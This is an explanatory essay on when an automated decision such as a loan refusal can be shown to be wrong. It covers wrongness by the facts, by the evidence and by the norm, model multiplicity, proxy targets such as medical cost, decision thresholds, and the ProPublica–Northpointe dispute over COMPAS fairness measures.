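*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because models construct probabilities. That may well resolve the philosophical puzzle, but whether the applicant gets a loan still depends on which of the two models the lender uses.

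### Reconciling two models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, accept that nobody can measure an individual's probability. But they show that two people who trust the same data cannot keep disagreeing about very many individuals, because they can use the disagreement to find a group on which at least one of their models is wrong.

Say the applicant hires an expert whose model gives her 0.76. To compare it with the bank's model, they use 20,000 loans from a period when the bank lent to almost everyone. Neither side may have trained its model on these loans. The procedure, called Reconcile, goes as follows:

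1. Find the borrowers for whom the two scores differ by more than a chosen margin, say 0.05.
2. Divide them into those to whom the expert's model gives the higher score and those to whom the bank's model does.
3. In each group, compare each model's average score with the share who actually repaid.
4. Pick the group and the model for which the group's share of all borrowers, multiplied by the square of the gap, is largest.
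5. Add the gap to (or subtract it from) that model's score for everyone in the group.
6. Start again with the corrected model, and stop when the models differ by more than the margin for only a few people, say 5%.

Suppose the expert's scores are higher than the bank's for 1,200 borrowers, averaging 0.76 against the bank's 0.64. Of these borrowers, 888 repaid, or 74%, so the bank's average is off by 0.10 and the expert's by 0.02. If this is the largest discrepancy, the bank's model is corrected by adding 0.10 to the score of everyone in the group. Our applicant's score is now 0.74, which is enough for a loan.

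There is always something to correct in the third step. Within each group, the two averages differ by more than 0.05, so the actual repayment rate must differ from at least one of them by more than 0.025. Each correction lowers the model's average squared error by the group's share times the square of the gap, here 0.06 × 0.10² = 0.0006. The process must end because every correction removes at least a fixed minimum amount of error, and the error cannot fall below zero. (The full procedure rounds the corrections slightly, which does not affect the argument.) Roth and Tolbert estimate that two models starting with a squared error of at most 0.1 need around 800 rounds and 34,000 cases to bring their scores within 0.05 of each other for 95% of people, which a computer can do in seconds.

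This is a strong reply to a bank that says its model is as good as any other. If somebody produces an equally accurate model that disagrees with it about many people, the bank can improve its own. The improved model may be harder to read, though, because a list of three rules could end up with several hundred corrections attached.

Reconcile guarantees agreement, but Roth and colleagues do not claim that the agreed forecasts are true. They compare two possible worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God tossed a coin for each day before the beginning of time to decide whether it would rain. No one could use weather records to tell which world they were in. Two forecasters who both announce a 50% chance every day agree with each other, but in the second world both are wrong every day, because the chance of rain is always either 0% or 100%.

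Two reconciled models may also still disagree about the person who complains. Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% about whom the models still differ. They can tell him only that few people are in his position. They suggest that, because such cases are few, an organisation could send them to a panel of experts or use whichever score is better for the person. If our applicant had been one of a small number of disputed cases, a bank with the second policy would have lent to her without any reconciliation.

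A more serious difficulty for lending is that the procedure needs data on outcomes, and its guarantee covers only the population those data come from. If the bank has for years refused everyone who scored below 0.70, its recent data contain no borrowers with whom to test a score of 0.64. The old loans can substitute only if people's circumstances have not changed much since.

### When the ground truth is a judgement

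Somebody has to decide whether a borrower who pays four months late has defaulted, so even repayment, treated so far as a plain fact, depends on a judgment. In other fields, the correct answer may be only what an expert said.

In medicine, some labels come from measurements and others from human judgment. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* contrasts a heart attack diagnosed from the level of a protein in the blood with a scan interpreted by a specialist. Both kinds of label can be biased, the first because an instrument may work less well for some groups of patients. But if a model trained on specialists' readings disagrees with a specialist, calling the model wrong assumes that the specialist was right.

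*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports how managers at a major US hospital evaluated five AI tools. The tools' makers claimed high accuracy for all five, which they had calculated by comparing the tools' outputs with labels from qualified experts. When the hospital tried the tools in practice, none met expectations. Looking for the reason, the managers began to doubt the labels. Experts know that their judgements are uncertain, and in their daily work they deal with this uncertainty in ways that a single label does not capture.

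Labels can also be plainly wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked the test data of ten widely used datasets, using an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels and human reviewers to examine them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at least 6% were. If 6% of the labels in a test are wrong, a model that gives the true answer every time will score only 94%.

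More data of the same kind will not necessarily reveal the problem. If one group of patients is diagnosed with a disease less often, either fewer of them have it or doctors miss it more often. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* stresses that observational data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers may need a specially designed experiment, a closer look at some of the records, or a second measure of health to compare with the first. It helps to check who recorded the facts, and how, before calling an outcome wrong.

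### What hindsight can fairly condemn

An outcome can turn out to be wrong even when the people who decided on it were not at fault. Freiesleben and colleagues think that, as a matter of moral principle, a student who did not cheat should be able to have the accusation overturned. That seems right even if the evidence against her looked strong at the time. The school may not have been careless, but once it learns that she did not cheat, it has no reason to let the punishment stand.

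The applicant has a weaker case because her proof will be weaker. Suppose another bank lends her the same sum on the same terms and she repays it. This is about as close as anyone can get to observing what would have happened if her own bank had made the loan. Her repayment gives her own bank a reason to treat her next application differently, but it does not show that the bank misjudged the first one, since a calibrated score of 0.64 implies that about 640 of every 1,000 such applicants would repay. If 800 of the 1,000 applicants with her score repaid loans elsewhere on the same terms, that would be evidence that the score was too low, and any of the 1,000 could use it.

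Judging decisions in hindsight is also biased, because it reveals only one kind of mistake. When a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see that the judge was wrong about him, but when a judge detains somebody who would have come back to court and harmed nobody, no one finds out. The same is true of loan officers, so if a bank judges them only by the mistakes it can see, their safest choice is to refuse loans.

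## Wrong by the evidence: when the information did not support the outcome

The applicant does not have to wait for hindsight. She can ask whether the information available when the bank decided supported a refusal, whatever she would have gone on to do. Freiesleben and colleagues make this standard exact by defining their three decisions about a borrower in symbols, writing 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal:

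- The correct decision is *y*, which is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would default.
- The warranted decision is *d*(*x*), which is 1 if *p*(*x*) > *τ* and otherwise 0. Here *x* stands for her true features, *p*(*x*) for the probability of repayment given those features, and *τ* for the threshold.
- The actual decision is *d̂*(*x̃*), which is 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ* and otherwise 0. Here *p̂* is the bank's model and *x̃* is what the bank has on file.

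The paper calls the bank's decision "normatively incorrect", or wrong by the facts, if it differs from the correct one. This happens when the bank refuses somebody who would have repaid or lends to somebody who will default. "Normative" here refers to the bank's own principle of lending to people who will repay, not to a moral verdict. A decision that differs from the warranted one is "epistemically incorrect", or wrong by the evidence.

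An inaccurate model or file matters only if it puts the score on the wrong side of the threshold. If a perfect model and file would have given the applicant 0.69, the bank's 0.64 was a poor estimate, but the evidence still supported refusing her.

### What an explanation can reveal about errors

Nobody can look up *p*(*x*), so the applicant needs some other sign that the bank got it wrong. Selbst and Barocas suggested that an explanation might provide one by showing that the model does something people know to be unreasonable.

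Freiesleben and colleagues found such a case in a set of 1,000 German loans. Their decision tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, also gave the size of the loan a positive weight. Asking for more money should not make anybody a safer borrower. (They had let the tree grow without limit, and its decisions were right for 68% of test cases. Approving everyone would have been right for 70%.)

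This looks like a strong complaint, yet they prove that complaints of this kind do not establish that the refusal itself was wrong. They consider three sorts of rule of thumb, pair each with a suitable explanation method, and assume for the sake of argument that the rule is true:

- *Continuity.* People with nearly identical files deserve the same decision. If a counterfactual reveals a nearly identical file that gets a different decision, the model decides wrongly about at least one file close to the applicant's.
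- *Monotonicity.* More income never makes repayment less likely. If LIME gives income a negative weight, and its simple model fits the bank's model closely enough, at least one score close to hers is inaccurate.
- *Reasons.* Certain facts are sufficient grounds for a loan. If an anchor shows that the model refuses people for whom other facts hold, and enough nearby files fall under both rules that the anchor's permitted exceptions cannot account for them, the model decides wrongly about at least one file close to hers.

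Each theorem shows that there is an error in the applicant's neighbourhood, but the error may concern somebody else. The monotonicity result is the weakest, because an inaccurate score does not necessarily lead to a wrong decision.

In one of their counterexamples, a lender knows a single feature *x*, which runs from 0 to 1, and lends when its model's score is above 0.5. The true probability of repayment is *x*, but the model is badly wrong and gives a score of 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* otherwise.

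| | *x* | True probability | Warranted decision | Score | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.20 | 0.20 | Refuse | 0.40 | Refuse |
| Counterfactual | 0.26 | 0.26 | Refuse | 0.52 | Lend |

(The paper puts the counterfactual at 0.25, but the score there is exactly 0.5, so the model would still refuse.) The two files should get the same decision but get different ones, so the refused applicant is right that the model is inconsistent. But the mistake was approving the other person's loan, and correcting it would mean refusing both applicants.

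Continuity is also least reliable near a lender's threshold, where counterfactuals are most striking because a small change can reverse the decision. Any such threshold will have nearly identical people on either side. In the example, somebody at 0.49 and somebody at 0.51 hardly differ, yet the evidence warrants refusing one and lending to the other.

The argument about reasons is less convincing. If some facts are always sufficient for a loan and they are true of the applicant, then refusing her was wrong, and she needs no anchor to prove it. The decision about the person in the paper's counterexample can be right because the reason rule does not cover that person. In practice, rules without exceptions are hard to find. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that large debts may outweigh a very high salary, which many people think is enough for a loan.

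Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give counterfactuals somewhat more weight, partly because they set a lower bar for them. They distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision, and they count a decision as contestable if there is a serious possibility of error. By that standard the German applicant has a good case, since a bank that finds its model favouring larger loans ought to review the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a starting point, but they consider it a weak one because most models are wrong somewhere.

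### False entries in the file

Freiesleben and colleagues look beyond explanations to three other kinds of evidence for overturning a decision: false data, disagreement between equally good models, and relevant facts that the model never used.

False data make the simplest case. Say the bank recorded the applicant's income as $30,000, but she can prove that it was $36,000. The bank reruns the model with the right figure and gets 0.73. (Adding 0.016 for each $1,000 would have given 0.736, but the model is not exactly linear.) The argument for reversing the refusal is short:

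1. Given accurate data, the model makes the warranted decision.
2. Given her accurate data, the model approves the loan.
3. The evidence therefore warranted a loan.
4. The bank refused her, so the refusal was wrong by the evidence.

The applicant cannot prove the first premise. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the bank can hardly deny it without questioning the model it relies on. This is a good answer to the bank, but it proves nothing about her. Perhaps the model overestimates how many people like her who earn $36,000 repay, and only 68% of them do. Then the evidence did warrant a refusal, and the bank reached it only because two errors cancelled out. But unless the bank has grounds for thinking so, it has no reason left to refuse her.

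The model also learned from recorded incomes. If past borrowers tended to exaggerate, those with a recorded income of $36,000 usually earned less, so someone with a verified income of $36,000 may be a safer borrower than a score of 0.73 suggests.

Many false entries make no difference to the decision. If her true income had been $33,000, her score would have risen only to 0.688, and the refusal would have been warranted despite the mistake. Errors in her favour also matter. Suppose she uses 90% of her available credit, not the 80% on file. Each extra percentage point lowers her score by 0.004, so correcting both this figure and her income brings the score back down to about 0.69. She has no incentive to report this error, so the bank should check the whole file before it reverses the decision.

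The more entries a form has, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, needs more than 130. Rudin observes that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half the forms will contain at least one error. With exactly 130 entries and independent errors, the figure is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

Rudin's three-rule model uses only age, sex and number of prior offences, so the same rate of mistyping would put errors in about 3% of its forms. This is a reason to prefer short models even if nobody asks for an explanation. Most of these errors are probably harmless, but Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes determined bail decisions.

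An applicant has to discover an error before she can prove it. Huang and Grote imagine a woman called Aisha, whose bank denies her a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain level would have got her the mortgage, and she knows hers is already below it, she will spot the mistake. She won't spot it if the bank gives her a different counterfactual.

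Our applicant, too, would notice the error if she were told "You would have been approved with an income of $34,000", because she earns $36,000, but not if she were told "You would have been approved if you had used 64% of your credit", which is equally true of the model. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should show people their records and ask whether they are correct. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend the same, and would also let people run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs to see whether a correction changes the result. The limit is needed because, as Huang and Grote note, someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information.

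### Equally good models that disagree

Suppose the file is accurate and she does earn $30,000. She might still have got the loan if the bank had built its model slightly differently. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that developers make some choices, such as the type of model, for good reasons, and others by convention. Some choices are arbitrary, such as the random number that starts training. Different choices can produce models that predict equally well overall but disagree about individuals.

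This is *model multiplicity*, also called the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. It can occur because accuracy reflects only the total number of errors, so equally accurate models can be wrong about different people. If two models are each wrong about 10 people in 100, they may be wrong about the same 10, or they may disagree about as many as 20.

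Say the bank trains 100 equally good models, of which 35 approve the applicant and 65 refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues reason as follows:

1. The evidence warrants either a loan or a refusal.
2. If it warrants a loan, the 65 models that refuse her are wrong.
3. If it warrants a refusal, the 35 models that approve her are wrong.
4. Either way, at least 35 of the 100 models are wrong about her.

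A model picked at random from the 100 therefore has a probability of at least 0.35 of deciding wrongly in her case. In general,

P(*d̂* ≠ *d*) ≥ min{P(*d̂* = 1), P(*d̂* = 0)},

where the probabilities range over the choices that developers might have made. The bank can estimate the bound by training a sample of models, though small samples give figures that are too low on average. If the true split is even and the bank trains only two models, for instance, they will agree half the time and suggest a bound of 0. The other half of the time they will suggest the correct 0.5, so the average estimate is 0.25.

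The bound of 0.35 describes a random draw before anybody knows which model comes up. It does not mean that her refusal had at least a 35% chance of being mistaken, because the bank has already drawn one of the 65 models that refuse her. If the evidence warrants a refusal, all 65 are right and the other 35 are wrong, so the bound is compatible with a refusal that was certainly correct. To work out the chance that this refusal was mistaken, one would also need to know how likely it was, before looking at the models, that the evidence warranted a loan.

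The bound applies equally to people who got their loans. Somebody whom 65 models approve and 35 refuse has the same 0.35, so a bank that reversed decisions on this ground alone would have to withdraw some approvals. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity the *conflict ratio*. It is the smaller of two shares, so it never exceeds 0.5 and cannot by itself show that an error is more likely than not. A low ratio doesn't rule out an error either. If all 100 models refused her, the ratio would be zero, but they might all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

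*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) more accurately describes multiplicity as a question of whether an equally valid model could have made a different prediction, not whether the prediction is correct. The applicant can fairly object that the bank had no evidence for choosing a model that refuses her over one that approves her.

How serious this objection is depends on the scores behind the votes. If all 100 scores lie between 0.64 and 0.73, the models broadly agree about her and differ only on which side of the cutoff she falls. The bank has little at stake, because a loan on the toy lender's terms to somebody with a 0.69 chance of repaying loses $10 on average. If the scores run from 0.40 to 0.90, the bank does not know how risky she is and should find out more before it decides. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026)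 suggests that disagreement among good models may be a sign that a case is fundamentally difficult. The bank should therefore tell her the range of scores as well as how many models approved her.

### How often good models disagree

Frohnapfel and colleagues measured disagreement on COMPAS data, using an algorithm that finds every simple decision tree that performs nearly as well as the best one. There were more than two million such trees, and for about 52% of people at least one tree contradicted the others. They also trained 500 models by more ordinary methods, varying the data and settings, and found conflicts for 48% of people. A bank could therefore estimate how common such disagreement is reasonably well without an exhaustive search.

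*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found less disagreement among models. It examined RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative models of similar quality and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. The models were unanimous about nearly 70% of these people, and two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time. For our applicant, with 35 approvals and 65 refusals, two random models would agree only 54% of the time.

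The models in Catalonia gave quite different weights to the same facts. They still agreed because they tended to make the same mistakes, and most of their disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo had required every model to raise the risk score when a risk factor got worse, and to have similar gaps in error rates between groups. They think these requirements may have excluded some models that would have disagreed.

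The 52% and the remaining 30% or so in Catalonia are not directly comparable. Both count anyone who gets a conflicting prediction from at least one model, so adding models can raise that number but not lower it. Frohnapfel and colleagues compared over two million models and also accepted a larger drop in accuracy from the best one. A bank that reports how many of its applicants get conflicting predictions should say how many models it compared and how much accuracy it was willing to give up.

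Researchers disagree about what to do with disputed cases. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that a person review them, which makes sense because the bound is weak evidence of error. Singh and Castillo give each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They describe this as a built-in appeal, since inmates automatically get what they would have won by objecting successfully.

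On the 2019 releases, their policy wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for their basic single models. But it missed 31% of those who did, up from 17%. The average of the two groups' accuracies barely changed, from 70.0% to 70.6%, so the policy mainly exchanged one kind of mistake for the other. They defend this exchange with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, since overestimating the risk harms the inmate. The argument is weaker for a bank. Lending to everyone approved by at least one of 100 models would get our applicant her loan, but it would in effect lower the threshold for disputed applicants, some of whom would end up with debts they could not repay.

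### Evidence the model never used

A refusal can be unwarranted even if the file is accurate and every model agrees. The bank's features do not include rent payments. If the applicant brings in ten years of rent receipts, and these put her in the half of people with her score who have a 0.80 chance of repaying, the evidence now supports a loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues call this *overruling evidence*. If *X* stands for the features the bank used and *E* for the additional ones, then *E* overrules the decision when exactly one of these two probabilities is above the threshold:

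P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) and P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *E*).

(The definition printed in the paper conditions both on *X* and *E*, which is evidently a slip, because the two could then never differ.) The refusal was warranted given the features the bank used, but not given those features and the receipts together. The paper's reason for preferring the fuller basis is the *principle of total evidence*, which it traces to Rudolf Carnap's 1947 work and which requires people to base their beliefs on all the evidence available.

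The results that support the principle assume that evidence costs almost nothing, so a bank deciding how much to collect must also consider the cost. On the toy lender's terms, a loan to somebody with a 0.80 chance of repaying earns $100 on average. If the bank checked the rent records of 1,000 people with a score of 0.64, it could make 500 such loans that it would otherwise have refused, and earn $50,000. The check is therefore worth up to $50 a person. If it costs more, the bank can reasonably refuse people without it, but it should still consider receipts that an applicant has already brought in.

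Freiesleben and colleagues also support the principle with a theorem. If two models are each as good as possible for the features they use, the one with additional features should, on average, make no more decisions that are wrong by the facts. This holds at a threshold of 0.50 but can fail at our bank's threshold of 0.70.

A bank has 200 applicants, each with a 0.75 chance of repaying. It lends to all of them and 50 default, so 25% of its decisions are wrong by the facts. With new evidence, the bank puts the probability at 0.69 for 100 of the applicants and 0.81 for the other 100. It now lends only to the second group, where 19 default, and refuses the first, where 69 would have repaid. As a result, 88 of its 200 decisions, or 44%, are wrong by the facts.

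The proof fails here because it assumes that the bank's rule makes as few mistakes as possible, which is not the bank's aim with a threshold of 0.70. Additional evidence cannot reduce the bank's expected profit, which here rises from $10,000 to $11,000. The principle of total evidence is still good advice for the bank, but following it may mean refusing more people who would have repaid.

People also tend not to volunteer evidence that would hurt their case. The 100 applicants with a probability of 0.69 have no reason to send in their rent records, so a bank that considers only what applicants volunteer will continue lending to them. To benefit from the new evidence, the bank has to ask every applicant for it.

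Even a bank willing to consider an applicant's rent receipts may not know how to use them, because its model has no input for them and the bank may have no data on how rent payments relate to loan repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate, and the applicant to have to explain why her evidence raises the probability of repayment enough to change the decision. They think a bank should be most open to such evidence when its model predicts poorly or her case is especially uncertain.

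Opacity makes the adjustment harder. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to factor in themselves. A judge who cannot see how the tool arrives at its score has little idea how much to adjust for this, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that the seriousness of the crime is missing. A loan officer looking at rent receipts faces a similar problem. If the model already uses something closely related to paying rent on time, such as a record of paying other bills, the officer may count the same evidence twice.

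New evidence can also undermine the reason for a prediction without making the prediction less likely to be true. Huang and Grote describe a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun, because he is vegan and vegan diets are often low in iron. He has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and his doctors have told him he is at risk of having too much iron. Huang and Grote think he could use this to argue that the model's pattern does not apply to him. The diagnosis removes the reason for the prediction, but thalassaemia often causes anaemia and tiredness itself, so his risk may be as high as the model predicted. To overrule the prediction, he would have to show that his risk is low given everything known about him, including the thalassaemia.

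Such arguments cannot challenge every mistaken refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an applicant who looks certain to default by every available measure but would win the lottery and repay the loan. Refusing that person is wrong by the facts, but no evidence anyone could have gathered at the time would have justified a different decision.

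## Wrong by the norm: when the system pursues the wrong aim or spreads errors unfairly

Suppose the applicant has none of the complaints discussed so far. The bank's software followed its rule, her file was accurate, 64% of people like her repay, and she would in fact have defaulted. The refusal could still be wrong by the norm. The bank may have predicted the wrong thing or set its threshold in the wrong place, or its mistakes may fall too heavily on one group of people. (A refusal can also be wrong because of the reason behind it, such as her neighbours' debts.)

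### Targets that stand in for something else

Organisations often care about things that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call these *constructs*. People measure a construct through a *proxy*, something observable that they believe is related to it. *Construct validity* is how well the resulting numbers capture the construct and suit their intended use.

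The bank wants creditworthy customers. Suppose it trained its model on whether past borrowers fell more than 90 days behind on their payments. A borrower who kept up by going without medical treatment counts as a success, and one who fell behind because her employer paid her wages four months late counts as a default. Even if the model predicted this target perfectly, the bank might have good reason to want a different one.

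Some poor proxies are easy to spot because their values fluctuate implausibly. Many American school districts judge teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, so his scores probably reflected something else. Poor proxies are harder to spot when they give plausible numbers that a model can predict well.

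### Medical cost in place of medical need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Unlike most outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, as well as data on patients' later outcomes. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

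The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of scores and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

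Both findings can be true because Black patients cost the health system $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including obstacles poor patients face in getting care, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes. A sick patient who never gets to see a specialist costs little, so an accurate prediction of her costs gives her a low score.

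To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, one at a time, until the next two patients were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way on different targets. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

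| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. A developer who looked only at accuracy might still have thought any of the targets acceptable, because all three models identified patients who were both expensive and ill.

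The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the model's target to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They did not have to change the training method or give the model the patients' race.

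Having doctors review the cases helped much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health among them would have given 26.9%.

This is strong evidence that the target did not suit a programme for patients with the greatest needs. There was some reason to choose cost, though, because the programme was also meant to save money. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need, and a patient with one badly managed illness may benefit more from a nurse than a patient with five stable ones.

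Although the software met its specification and forecast her costs correctly, a sick patient with a low score could still complain that the hospital ranked patients by cost when it meant to rank them by need. She could point to healthier patients who got places.

### Seven checks on a proxy

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity and argue that checking them can reveal such problems before anyone uses a system. The table applies them to medical cost as a measure of need.

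| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the numbers look plausible? | Yes, sicker patients usually cost more |
| Content validity | Do they capture the whole construct and nothing else? | No, cost also depends on access to care |
| Convergent validity | Do they agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Only partly, since equally costly patients can differ in health |
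| Discriminant validity | Do they avoid capturing other constructs? | No, they also reflect racial differences in access to care |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts that did not go into them? | Not equally well for Black and White patients |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they support well-founded beliefs about the construct? | No, they make Black patients look healthier than they are |
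| Consequential validity | What happens when people use them? | Sick Black patients miss out on help |

Cost looks like a plausible proxy, which may help explain its popularity. Obermeyer and colleagues report that an actuarial society compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, so a proxy may be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Predicted cost would suit an insurer setting next year's budget.

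The same questions arise when one AI system grades another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that researchers use to judge other models' answers.

### Whose gains and losses set the threshold

A bank with a good target still needs a threshold. Our bank's 0.70 is the point at which it breaks even. The usual method, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out, is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. If a default costs *L* and a repaid loan earns *G*, the threshold is then

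*L* / (*L* + *G*).

In hundreds of dollars, this is 7 / (7 + 3) for our bank.

This calculation counts only the bank's money. Suppose a repaid loan is also worth 4 to the applicant, because it lets her buy a car and take a better job. The total benefit is then 3 + 4 = 7, and the threshold falls to 7 / (7 + 7) = 0.50. Refusing her at 0.64 was wrong by a norm that gives her interests the same weight as the bank's, even though her file, the model and her chance of repaying are the same.

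A default would hurt her as well. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that borrowers who default face fees, penalties and trouble getting credit later. If a default costs her 4, the threshold is (7 + 4) / (11 + 7) = 0.61, and the bank should still lend. If it costs her 6, the threshold is 13 / 20 = 0.65, and the refusal is right. Whether the bank should lend therefore depends on how much a default would cost her, which the bank has probably never tried to estimate.

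The bank could object that it would lose an average of $60 on each loan to somebody with her score, and that it has no duty to absorb that loss. The objection is serious, because adding up everyone's gains does not settle who should pay for the losses. But the bank may have options besides refusing. If it earned $394 on a repaid loan instead of $300, it would break even at 0.64, provided the higher price did not make her more likely to default. The loan would still be worth about $306 to her if she repaid it.

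A lender that keeps a default decision threshold of 0.5 treats approving a bad borrower and refusing a good one as equally bad mistakes, perhaps without realising it. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide to a popular software library, warns that the library's default of 0.5 is probably not the best threshold for a given task. In its example, which uses German credit data, approving a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one, so Elkan's method gives a threshold of 5 / (5 + 1), or about 0.83.

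Philosophers discuss such choices as problems of *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a conclusion that turns out to be false. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so scientists have to judge when the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

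Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. On this view, the people who built the bank's model make no value judgement, because they supply the 0.64 and the credit committee chooses the 0.70.

In her 2000 work on inductive risk, Heather Douglas argued that scientists already judge which mistakes matter when they select methods and classify data, which makes this division of labour hard to maintain. Counting late payers as defaulters, for instance, lowers the scores of people like them, so the score of 0.64 already reflects such a judgement.

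*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the idea to research on how well models can predict the course of people's lives. If researchers wrongly conclude that the models predict poorly, governments may miss a chance to make their policies more effective. If they wrongly conclude that the models predict well, governments may waste money and harm people they meant to help.

### How ProPublica and Northpointe counted the same mistakes

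Even with a sound target and a defensible threshold, a system's mistakes may fall more heavily on one group. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, which rates defendants on a scale from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the ratings of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with records of new arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a rating of 5 or more as "higher risk". Its figures include these:

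| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, rated higher risk | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| New arrest | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, rated low risk | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Rated higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, new arrest | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

COMPAS's *false positive rate* is the share of people without a new arrest whom it rated higher risk, and its *false negative rate* is the share of people with a new arrest whom it rated low risk. ProPublica concluded from these two rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

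Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected that conclusion in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. The company relied on the tool's *precision*, the share of people rated higher risk who are arrested again. Precision was about the same for Black and White defendants, so a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups.

ProPublica and the company divided the same mistakes by different totals. ProPublica confused the two totals in a reply to the company, writing that 45% of higher-risk Black defendants were misclassified. In fact, 45% of the Black defendants who had no new arrest had been rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of White defendants had no new arrest, so by this measure the tool was slightly harder on White defendants.

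Different measures matter to different people. A judge who sees a "higher risk" rating wants to know how often such ratings are right, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to rate them "higher risk" anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

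### Why the fairness measures conflict

Northpointe could not have satisfied both sides by adjusting COMPAS. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the measures are linked by

FPR = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is the precision, and *b* is the *base rate*, the share of the group who reoffend. If a tool has the same precision for two groups with different base rates, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the tool never wrongly flags anybody.

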